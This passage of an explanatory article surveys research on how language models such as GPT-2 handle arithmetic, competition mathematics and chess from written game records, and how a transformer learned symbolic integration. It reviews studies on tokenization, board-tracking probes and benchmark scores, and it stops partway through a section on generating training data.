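In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested how the way numbers are written affects a model's ability to learn addition. They trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5 on 1,000 additions at a time. With ordinary notation, it barely learned two-digit addition and got nothing right when the maximum length was five digits or more. Putting spaces between the digits, so that each became its own token, helped a good deal. Labeling each digit with its power of ten, so that 832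 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", raised accuracy to nearly 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits. But with ten million training examples, the model reached about 98% even with ordinary notation on numbers of up to 30 digits. Irregular tokens seem to make addition much slower to learn, but not impossible.

*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on numbers broken down into units, tens, hundreds and so on. Calculon did well on four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 mostly got wrong, although multiplication remained difficult. The notation helped only when the model had been trained on it. Using it in GPT-3's prompt, without further training, gave worse results than OpenAI had reported for ordinary numbers.

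Carrying is the second difficulty. A person adds from right to left, but GPT-2 writes the answer from left to right. In the example, it has to produce 500 in a single prediction, with both carries already worked out. If the second number were 2250, the answer would be 4499, so changing one units digit by 1 changes three digits of the answer. Sometimes even the first digit depends on the units, as in Nogueira and colleagues' example of 52 + 148, where the 2 in 200 requires a carry from the units to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds.

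GPT-2 makes each prediction in a single pass through its layers, of which it has between 12 and 48, depending on the model's size. This limits how many calculations can depend on one another, which could matter for very long numbers. The limit is a weak explanation for failures on short numbers, because a network can work out many carries in parallel. T5 also has a fixed number of layers. In another experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, all four sizes of T5 tested learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits with over 99% accuracy while writing the answer from left to right. Accuracy was about the same when the models wrote the digits in reverse, which makes carrying easier.

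A model can also get a first digit right without carrying. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024), two openly available models predicted with high confidence that the answer to 592 × 392 starts with a 2. The exact product is 232,064, and rounding to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit.

Three sizes of T5 trained on numbers of up to 15 digits got none of the 20-digit additions right, so they had not learned a rule that works for numbers of any length.

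### Why familiar numbers are easier

The third difficulty is that some numbers are much rarer than others in the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models. They chose these models because their training text is public, so they could count how often each number appears. They then asked the models to multiply and add pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50.

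The performance gap is the average accuracy on problems whose first number is in the most frequent tenth, minus the average for the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, with a gap of 78 percentage points, and 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, though the two are about equally hard by hand.

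To look for memorization in GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers had searched the training text for their three-digit test problems in two common forms. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which a table of memorized answers would not produce. Both findings are good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorized whole problems. But Razeghi and colleagues' results suggest that searching for whole problems is not enough, since accuracy also varies with how common the individual numbers are.

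The researchers do not claim that frequency causes the difference. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method, and this could explain part of the gap. It doesn't easily explain the difference between 24 and 23. The gap also disappeared on one task, converting decades to years. Given 16 examples, GPT-J got every conversion right, presumably because it only had to add a zero.

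Beren notes in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) that years from 1930 to 2020 have their own tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 can therefore receive each number in 1999 + 2001 as a single unit with no separate digits. This sum is slightly harder by hand than 2249 + 2251, since it has three carries instead of two. If GPT-2 resembles GPT-J, it should still do better on 1999 + 2001, because those numbers are much more common.

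None of these three difficulties explains GPT-2's mistake with the trophies. Two, one and three are very common numbers, and adding them requires no carrying. GPT-2's more basic problem was recognizing that a short story about a table called for addition. So LeCun's explanation fits multi-digit sums better than the example he was responding to.

### A circuit that compares years

GPT-2 could still do some real computation with numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the smallest GPT-2 with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32.

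They ran 10,000 prompts with varying nouns and years. For each, they added up the probabilities of all years after the starting year and subtracted those of the starting year and earlier ones. The score can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 averaged 81.7%. If nearly all the probability went to two-digit years, about 91% of it went to later ones. Probabilities rose sharply just after the starting year and fell again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because most wars in the training text were shorter than that.

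The researchers then looked for the circuit responsible, meaning a small part of the network that is enough to do the task. Each of this model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at a single position. The researchers used a method called path patching:

1. They ran a prompt normally and recorded the score.
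2. They made a copy of the prompt in which the starting year ended in 01.
3. They fed the signal from this copy into one component, along one route through the network, and left everything else unchanged.
4. If the score fell, that route mattered for the task.

A few attention heads in the middle layers carry the starting year to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in the last four layers then use it to raise the probabilities of later years. The combined output of just the ten most important neurons in one of these MLPs approximates the comparison, though no single neuron makes it alone.

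To check the result, the researchers gave the altered year to most of the network and the real year only to the circuit. The score was still 72.7%. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 favored impossible years. This is much stronger evidence than a list of good answers, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the output changed with it. Later work on newer models, including *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), also suggests that models compute sums in their final MLPs.

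GPT-2 also relied on largely the same circuit outside sentences about wars, for example to complete a price range from "$17YY to $17", where YY stands for any two digits. It used the same components even when the answer should have been smaller, so given an event that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it wrongly predicted a later year. For "17YY is smaller than 17", the circuit would have given a correct answer, but GPT-2 relied on other components and always repeated YY.

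Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism falls between memorization and a general ability to compare numbers. The MLPs could contain something like a lookup table that lists the later years for each starting year. But GPT-2 still had to recognize a suitable sentence, find the relevant number and use it, which is more than recalling a sentence from WebText.

### GPT-2 on competition problems

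Solving a competition problem takes several steps, and often an idea about how to begin. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 such problems from US high-school contests. They gave GPT-2 far more help than Marcus did.

The researchers first trained the model on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and solutions, then fine-tuned it on 7,500 of the competition problems and tested it on the remaining 5,000. They also split numbers into single digits instead of irregular tokens. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer, apart from minor differences in format.

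| GPT-2 size (parameters) | All subjects | Prealgebra | Precalculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Precalculus covers topics that students learn before calculus, such as trigonometry and complex numbers. It was the largest model's best subject of the seven, but each subject has only about 700 test problems on average, so the standard error is around one percentage point and the ranking means little. These scores are unrelated to the separate transformer that learned symbolic integration.

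The largest GPT-2 solved about 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. For comparison, the researchers gave several university students 20 problems each, with one hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a solution before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that an early mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong. Even when they gave the 0.7-billion-parameter model the whole correct solution except the final answer, it got only about 40% right. In one case the largest model reached the correct answer, 8, through false algebraic steps. Scoring only the final answer cannot detect such errors, but a machine-checked proof would.

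GPT-2's probabilities were also a poor guide to which answers were right. Its average probability per token was often close to 100%, even for wrong answers. When a randomly chosen correct answer was compared with a randomly chosen incorrect one, the correct answer had the higher confidence 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-2's probabilities had been fairly well calibrated on trivia, but that was a different task and the model had not gone through this extra training.

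Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if accuracy kept rising so slowly with model size, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They correctly concluded that progress would require new methods as well as larger models.

### Arithmetic and competitions in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, much smaller models than GPT-3 could do simple sums without a calculator. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, got 100% of additions and subtractions right. OLMo 2, with 7 billion, got 99% of additions and 99.5% of subtractions right, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion, got 98.5% and 99.5%. These were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants or in arithmetic. The researchers also found that the models process different digit positions along separate internal pathways, which is closer to adding in columns than anything known about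 GPT-2.

Both training data and tokenization had changed since GPT-2. Beren found that newer models split numbers much more regularly, but it isn't clear from these scores how much of the improvement came from that. The scores also cover only simple sums. For long calculations, it is easier to let a model use a calculator or write a short program. The score then measures whether the model set up the right calculation, since the tool does the arithmetic.

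In April 2025, OpenAI published scores with and without tools for o4-mini, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose earlier problems are among the hardest in the MATH dataset, o4-mini got 92.7% without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code. OpenAI warned against comparing the second figure with the scores of models that had no tools. Even the first is far above anything GPT-2 achieved, and o4-mini reached it by writing out its working, which had made GPT-2 worse.

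Olympiad problems are harder still. *MathNet* (April 2026) collected 30,676 of them from 47 countries and reported scores of 78.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It is unclear from these headline figures whether the models could run code, so they are not directly comparable with either of o4-mini's scores. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since then.

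## Chess learned from written game records

Chess players write down their games move by move, and websites hold millions of these records as plain text. In December 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Gwern Branwen, who had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry and folk music, whether it could also learn chess. Branwen passed the idea to a collaborator, Shawn Presser, who had a chess-playing GPT-2 running within a week. Alexander played against it and described the game in his January 2020 Slate Star Codex post, *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*.

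### How a game becomes text

A chess square's name combines its column letter (a to h, counted from White's left) and its row number (1 to 8, counted from White's side). The white king, for example, starts on e1. In standard notation, a move consists of a capital letter for the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, and no letter for a pawn) and the square it moves to, so Nf3 means that a knight moves to f3. An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks check (an attack on the king), and O-O stands for castling, in which the king and a rook move together. A game record lists White's move before Black's in each numbered pair, as in "1. d4 Nf6 2. e3 g6".

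A program gets a move from the model by prompting it with the game so far and reading the next move from the continuation. The program then adds the opponent's reply to the text and repeats the process.

This notation leaves out the position. "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but not its starting square, and the text never lists the pieces still on the board. To find out what is on a square, a reader has to replay the game from the beginning, as players do in blindfold chess. Branwen saw this as the main handicap, because the model's position had to be "built up from scratch from the history every time". Even MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games without being given the rules, receives the whole position at every move. Branwen suggested rewriting the records to include the position in which each move was played.

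### Invalid moves and the filter

GPT-2 could not play chess before fine-tuning. In *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, Stöckl (2021) gave the original models the opening moves "e4 d5". The smallest model continued with strings such as "e5 e8 8 f8)" and soon produced e9, a square that does not exist. The next size up skipped to move 18, and the two largest did no better. Stöckl suspects that the web pages in GPT-2's training data contained too few games, in too many formats.

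Presser's fine-tuned GPT-2 played openings well but tended to make an invalid move at about move 11. Many recorded games share the same first moves, so a model can get through an opening by reproducing memorized moves. Later positions are mostly new, so making a legal move depends on tracking where the pieces are.

If each of a model's moves has the same probability q of being illegal, the model makes its first illegal move, on average, on its move number 1/q. A first illegal move at about move 11 therefore corresponds to an error rate of roughly 9%. The real rate was presumably lower in the opening and higher afterwards.

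To deal with illegal moves, Presser used a program that replayed the game, checked whether the model's next move was legal, and discarded it if not, so that the model had to produce another. A model whose moves are legal 90% of the time has only a 1.5% chance of producing 40 legal moves in a row, but with a filter it needs an average of 1.1 tries per move. Spectators see a complete, legal game and may credit the model with following the rules, much as readers of *The Economist* credited GPT-2 with Tom Standage's selection.

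The filter does not reject bad moves that are legal. To reject those, a programmer would also need an engine, a program that looks ahead and evaluates the resulting positions.

### How GPT-2 lost its queen

Alexander, who plays only once every couple of years, had the white pieces. Both sides had castled by move 11, and the game continued:

12\. Qe1 Nd7 13. Ne4 Qa5 14. Qxa5

1. A black bishop was attacking the white queen, so Alexander moved the queen to e1.
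2. GPT-2 moved a knight to d7.
3. Alexander moved a knight from c3 to e4, where it attacked the black queen on c5.
4. GPT-2 moved its queen to a5. This square is on the same diagonal as e1, and there was no longer anything in between.
5. Alexander took the queen, and GPT-2 had no piece that could take back.

Black lost its queen by moving it to a5, when it could have gone safely to b6. ggreer, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, ran the game through an engine and found that it had been close until this mistake. ggreer's explanation is that a black queen on a5 often gives check, because the white king starts at the other end of that diagonal. In this game, White had castled and then put a queen on e1, so a move that works well in many similar games failed.

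The notation made this hard to see. Three moves had changed the diagonal, but only "Qe1" includes the relevant square. "O-O" does not include e1, the square the king left, and "Ne4" does not include c3, the square the knight left. GPT-2 had also played Qa5 at move 7, when it was a reasonable move because the knight on c3 still blocked the diagonal and the queen was safe.

GPT-2 later captured a rook, but Alexander checkmated it on move 26. ggreer also beat it in 29 moves. In a second game, ggreer had a slightly worse position when the computer running the model stopped. Branwen thought Alexander may have done better than expected by playing badly, since weak moves led to positions rare in the training data.

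### Predicting moves and trying to win

Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2 was "just guessing how the game will continue". If so, an opponent's blunder could make GPT-2 play worse, because blunders usually occur in games between weak players. Someone else asked how anyone could tell this guessing from trying to win, since the players in the records were presumably trying to win.

Strong players usually choose good moves, so the most likely move is often a good one, and in most positions nobody could tell whether a program was predicting the likely move or looking for a good one. A program like AlphaZero plays against itself and is trained to favor moves that lead to wins, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the moves people played, including their mistakes.

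If 20% of recorded players blunder in some position, an ideal predictor would blunder there 20% of the time with sampling, but never with greedy decoding. A model can therefore play better than the people it imitates if they make different mistakes. But it can't avoid a mistake that most of them make, and it isn't trained to prefer a winning move that they rarely find.

### The Chess Transformer and the rating of 2,637

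In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 for 30,000 training steps on 2.8 million games. Most came from a collection of games played since 1990 between players rated above 2,000. The model produced recognizable openings, including the English and the Slav, and its games averaged 67 moves. The researchers also built an interface that let people play against a version of GPT-2 and filtered out illegal moves.

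The paper puts the illegal-move rate at 10%. Elsewhere it reports that 2–8% of the output in each run failed, through illegal moves or otherwise unplayable games, and it counts 971 generated games as valid. These figures are hard to reconcile. If each individual move had a 10% chance of being illegal, fewer than one in a million 67-move games, which contain 134 individual moves counting both sides, would be legal throughout.

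Judging by one of the printed games, "valid" seems to have meant something weaker than legal. The game follows a well-known line of the Sicilian Defense for eight moves. On move 9, White captures on e6 with a rook, although neither white rook can reach that square. By move 18, a pawn on the a-file makes a capture on the same file, although pawns capture only diagonally.

Noever and colleagues also write that the output "mimics the Elo rank of 2,637". Elo is the standard rating system in chess, and 2,500 is the usual threshold for a grandmaster. A player with rating A has an expected score against a player with rating B of

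1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%. A rating measures strength because it comes from results against rated opponents, and the 2,637 does not come from any such results. In some of the training data, each game began with its result and the two players' ratings, so the model learned to write ratings as well. The 2,637 seems to be the average rating that it wrote at the top of its own games.

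Another of their checks has the same weakness. The higher-rated player won 70.9% of the generated games, but the ratings and the result both come before the first move, so a model could pass this check without producing any moves.

The researchers call the quality of GPT-2's play "a major challenge" for their approach. They do not claim that it had grandmaster strength, and they leave a proper rating to later work.

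Later research shows that a model can play well below the rating given in its input text. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model initialized with the parameters of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained on 91 million online games. Allie receives both players' ratings before the first move. Set to play at its opponents' level, it performed like a 2,136-rated player against people rated around 2,500. With greedy decoding and a fixed setting of 2,500, it reached 2,260 against similar opponents. It reached 2,528 only when the researchers added a search through possible future moves. Allie had far more training data than Noever and colleagues' model and almost never made an illegal move, but without search it still fell at least 240 points short of the rating it was given.

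### Tests of board tracking

A model may make an illegal move because it has not learned how a piece moves, or because it applies the right rule to the wrong position. Counting illegal moves does not distinguish between these causes.

Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, tested only whether a model could learn how the pieces move. They turned about 23,000 games into English sentences, such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4", and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them. The model generated 156,316 moves, of which 503 (0.32%) were wrong. Queen moves had the highest error rate, at 2.04%. When the researchers cut the training text from about 800,000 lines to 50,000, 63% of bishop moves were wrong, but only 0.26% of pawn moves were.

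The 0.32% is not comparable with the 10% for the Chess Transformer, because Feldman and Bucchiarone checked each move only against the rules for that piece and ignored the rest of the board. A rook that jumped over its own pawns would have passed. Their result suggests that GPT-2 easily learned how each piece moves but had difficulty keeping track of the position.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used a notation that makes it simple to test whether a model is tracking the position. The notation gives each move's starting square and then its destination, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". If the prompt ends with "f1", the model has to complete the move with a destination for the piece on f1. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model was not tracking that this piece is a bishop, since bishops move diagonally. An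 answer of g2 would suggest that it was not tracking the pawn there.

In other models, the researchers added the letter of the moving piece to a random share of the training moves. They could then end a prompt with "N", for knight, and check whether the model named a square with a knight on it. They trained the models from scratch on chess alone, using the design of the smallest GPT-2. The test had 1,000 positions, each reached after 51 to 100 moves and none from a game opening seen in training.

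| Training games | Finds the piece that moved next | Legal destination for that piece | Legal destination for another movable piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 91.9% |

When trained on enough games, the models nearly always located the pieces, even deep into a game. They did worse when the prompt named a piece other than the one the human player moved next. Such a piece has legal moves but often no sensible ones, so patterns learned from the training games help less.

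An accuracy of 97.7% is too low to get through a full game reliably, because the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row is only 39%. The test had also made the task easier by supplying a piece that could move. When the researchers limited the model to the last 50 tokens, or 25 individual moves, accuracy with 50,000 training games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. With that limit, the model can't see where a piece went if it last moved before those 25 moves.

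Stöckl ran a different test on GPT-2 models in three sizes, fine-tuned on about 100,000, 577,000 or 2.16 million games. The models continued games from three kinds of starting point, and Stöckl counted the correct moves before the first mistake:

- 25 games from five common openings, where recall is enough at first.
- 100 positions after ten moves of real games that were not in the training data.
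- 100 positions after ten random moves, most of which never occur in human games.

The random positions were by far the hardest, and the models made only a few correct moves on average. More training games helped in both of the harder tests, while model size made little difference. Models trained on the smallest set appeared to learn fastest when judged by next-token accuracy, a usual measure of language models, but they produced fewer legal moves.

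Stöckl also found a group of neurons in one model that was active on row numbers and another that was active on columns and piece names. This is only a hint that the model represents the board internally, because row numbers and piece names also appear in the text, and neurons could respond to them without tracking the position. In a complicated position from a famous 1956 game, the same model tried to recapture a piece on the d-file with a rook or a queen, but neither piece could do it. The model seems to have applied a usually sensible rule, recapturing, in a position where it didn't work.

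### Evidence of an internal board

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides much stronger evidence. Karvonen trained two small GPT models from scratch to predict the text of 16 million online games one character at a time. The larger had 50 million parameters, a thirtieth as many as the largest GPT-2. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1,300. Memorized games can't explain this, because every game in a sample of 100 differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

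Karvonen used linear probes to test whether the model represented the board. A probe takes the numbers that one layer of the network produces and computes a weighted sum for each possible content of a square: empty, or one of the 12 kinds of piece. A probe this simple cannot work out the position from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation. The best probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in new games. Probes of an untrained network with random parameters reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold their original pieces.

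A network could contain this information without using it. Karvonen therefore edited the internal board and watched the moves change:

1. Find a piece that the model is about to move, such as a pawn on c2.
2. Subtract the probe's pattern for "my pawn on c2" from the network's activity, and leave the text of the game alone.
3. Sample five moves and check whether they are legal on a board without that pawn.

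The edit raised the share of legal moves on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without it, the model made illegal moves mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. Hanna and colleagues found the same kind of evidence for GPT-2's comparison of years. The edit also blurred the model's representation of the other pawns.

A network trained only to predict the next character can learn to track a chessboard and use that information to choose moves. Presser's GPT-2 may not have done this well, however. Karvonen's models were trained only on chess, and their far lower rate of illegal moves suggests that they tracked the board more accurately than Presser's did.

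### Legality in unusual positions

A model that has learned the rules should follow them in any position, including ones that no sensible game would reach. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on human games and on games made of random legal moves, and recorded how often its most probable move was legal.

| Positions | Legal first choice |
|---|---|
| Human games | 100.0% |
| Human games, king in check | 100.0% |
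| Random games | 99.9% |
| Random games, king in check | 96.6% |

A player in check must move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack, so few moves are legal and a small mistake about the position is more likely to lead to an illegal move. Allie never failed this test in human games, but it failed in about one in 29 positions from random games.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Allie has learned the rules and applies them "reasonably well" in unfamiliar positions. That is fair, since Allie did much better than Stöckl's models, which lasted only a few moves after a random start, and it had more than 40 times as many training games. Still, Allie's reliability depended partly on how closely a position resembled its training data. The rules for check are the same in both kinds of game, and a rules program would score 100% on all four rows.

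### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general text model, and users soon found that it played chess well. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to an online chess site. The prompt was a game record whose heading named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by the moves so far. The model played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making several illegal moves.

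This model also gave an example of the difference between predicting moves and trying to win. In a joke opening called the Bongcloud, White moves the king forward on the second move, a terrible move. The model played the same move for Black, one of the worst replies available. It was still a good prediction, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in.

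Carlini then tested whether the history of a game affects the model's choice when the position is the same. A program called proofgame found other legal move sequences that reached the positions in a set of chess puzzles. These sequences were absurd, with queens given away for nothing. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after them as after the real games. An ordinary chess engine evaluates only the current position, so the earlier moves would not affect its choice.

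Carlini offered two explanations. The strange moves may have suggested that the players were weak, making weak moves the most likely continuation. Or they may have disrupted the model's record of where the pieces were.

Karvonen's experiments support the first explanation without ruling out the second. The larger model scored 69.6% against weak Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. A probe trained to estimate the players' skill classified 99.4% of these randomized games as low-skilled. When Karvonen added a pattern associated with highly rated players to the network's activity, the score in games with random openings rose to 43.2%. The same change raised the score from the normal start only slightly, to 72.3%.

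Much of the lost strength was therefore still available, and the model had been playing at the level the opening moves implied, as the commenter on Slate Star Codex had predicted in 2020. The rest of the drop could come from mistakes about the board, or from an edit too crude to restore full strength.

### General models in 2025 and 2026

Newer general models are much better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, but their chess results were mixed. *ChessArena* (2025) ranked Maia-1100 first, ahead of OpenAI's o3. Maia-1100 is a specialized network that imitates human players rated around 1,100. The benchmark also separated answers that its software could not read from answers that broke the rules:

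| Model | Given a list of legal moves? | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 67.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 0.0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |

Nearly all of o3's failures were in the format of its answers, which is why the last column makes it look worse at following the rules than Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model with extra chess training. When the software could read o3's move, the move was legal about 97% of the time. Qwen3-8B-Chess always answered in the right format, but it broke the rules in three moves out of ten when it wasn't given a list of legal moves, and almost never when it was. Choosing from a list removes most of the need to work out the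 position, so a high score with a list is weak evidence of board tracking.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that, on average across six models and settings, 2.64% of answers were not in valid chess notation. Claude Opus accounts for most of this, with a rate of 14.4%. The other five rates ranged from 0.07%, for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, to 0.67%, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These figures do not include illegal moves written in valid notation.

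*LLM CHESS* (2025) measured playing strength. The best models, o3 and o4-mini, had win/loss scores of at least 90% against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers then matched their strongest models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength, mostly at beginner settings rated between 250 and 750, although o3 also played against a stronger setting. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model had beaten an opponent rated around 1,300 more often than not, but different engines and rules make ratings hard to compare across studies.

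One reason may be that these chat models answer a request for a move, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a game record. Zhang and colleagues noted that prompting with a game record, as they did with GPT-3.5, did not work with OpenAI's chat models. The newer results may therefore partly reflect how well the task suits the model. They also cover no models after GPT-5, and later ones may do better.

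### Training on an engine's moves

Researchers have since tried Branwen's idea of showing the model the position, often with an engine instead of a human player supplying the move. Seeing the position means the model doesn't have to replay the game, and training on an engine's moves means it imitates the engine instead of people. A perfect copy of a strong engine would play winning chess, even though its training still rewarded only prediction. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 network by Anian Ruoss and others that learned from an engine's evaluations and reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead.

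Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three versions of a 25-million-parameter model called KinGPT on pairs of a position and its best move. One learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, another from 54,681 positions in games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, and the third from both. Tang tested them on 300 puzzles (600 positions in total) with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves. The table gives their results for a single try alongside those of RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, and ChessGPT, which other researchers made by training RedPajama on chess text.

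| Model | Legal move | Correct move |
|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 98.5% | 81.7% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 27.9% |
| RedPajama | 19.3% | 1.2% |

KinGPT beat a model more than 100 times its size, and its best version did slightly better than Stockfish on its weakest setting, which found 79.3% of the moves. Tang argues that high puzzle scores do not show that a model understands chess, since KinGPT can do nothing but solve puzzles.

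The argument shows that a puzzle score does not prove understanding, but it is weaker evidence that KinGPT merely matches patterns. Tang removed the test positions from the training data, so a legal-move rate of 99.5% means KinGPT followed the rules in positions it had not seen, although they were of a familiar type.

The version trained on engine games did so badly that Tang considers the type of position a dominant factor in legality. But this version also had about 244 times fewer positions than the puzzle version and went through them thousands of times, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position type from that of the data shortage. Training another version on 54,681 puzzle positions would be a fairer comparison.

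Tang also found that small changes to the prompt affected the results. ChessGPT's developers had reported that its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt said that a checkmate was available, and took this as a sign that it understood the rules. On Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%. The hint reduced RedPajama's share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%, but raised the share for OpenLLaMA, a model of the same size trained on the same text, from 5.5% to 20.0%.

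Finally, Tang allowed each model up to ten tries per position. In one version of the test, Stockfish and a rules program checked each move and returned the reason for any rejection. With this feedback, RedPajama produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions and a correct one in 21.2%. With ten tries but no feedback, it produced a legal move in 50.8% and a correct one in 2.0%.

Tang presents this as an alternative to training on chess that needs fewer resources, but the feedback included a list of legal moves. The paper's two examples list 50 and 32 legal moves. If only one move were correct, a program that picked nine different moves at random from these lists would find it 18% or 28% of the time, so RedPajama's 21.2% may be due almost entirely to chance. ChessGPT-Base, which already had some knowledge of chess, scored 58.7% with ten tries and no feedback, but only 33.8% with feedback. The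 58.7% counts a position as solved if any of the ten moves was right, so in a real game the model would still need an engine to choose among them.

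## Calculus: a transformer that learned to integrate, and the tests it failed

The system that learned calculus was a six-layer transformer, not GPT-2. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Lample and Charton, two researchers at Facebook, trained it from scratch only on formulas. It had half as many layers as the smallest GPT-2, and they found that larger versions did no better.

Its main task was integration, the reverse of differentiation. Differentiating a function gives its derivative, which is its rate of change. The derivative of x² is 2x, so x² is an integral of 2x. So is x² + 7, since adding a constant doesn't change the derivative. A few rules are enough to differentiate any ordinary formula, but integration is much harder, and the techniques students learn may not work on a given problem. Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and SymPy are programs that manipulate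 formulas by exact rules. For integration they rely on the Risch algorithm, which takes more than 100 pages to describe in full.

The researchers expected a network to do well at integration because it often depends on recognizing patterns. For example, if y is a formula and y′ is its derivative, the expression yy′/√(y² + 1) suggests an integral containing √(y² + 1). "Integration is one of the most pattern recognition-like problems in math," Charton told Quanta Magazine (2020).

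### Formulas as sequences

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, but a formula has the structure of a tree. The last step in evaluating 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) is the first addition, so the first plus sign goes at the top of the tree, with 2 and the multiplication sign below it. The multiplication sign has 3 and the second plus sign below it, and the second plus sign has 5 and 2 below it.

Prefix notation lists the tree from the top down, putting each operation before what it applies to. The example becomes "+ 2 × 3 + 5 2", which needs no brackets. Numbers become a sign followed by separate digits, which avoids the irregular number tokens that made arithmetic harder for GPT-2.

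Lample and Charton treated integration as translation. Their network takes the problem's tokens as input and generates the answer's tokens by greedy decoding or beam search, both of which work the same way in GPT-2.

### Three ways to make training pairs

The training data consisted of problems paired with their answers. To make these pairs, the researchers first generated random formulas with up to 15 operations. The formulas combined x and whole numbers from −5 to 5, using the four basic operations of arithmetic and 15 functions such as the logarithm and the sine. About 10³⁴ such formulas are possible. The researchers used three methods to turn the random formulas into training pairs.

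In forward generation, a program writes a random formula and SymPy integrates it. For example, integrating x(x + 4)/(x + 2) gives x²/2 + 2x − 4 log(x + 2). If SymPy can't find an integral, the program discards the formula, so this method produces only problems that existing software can solve.

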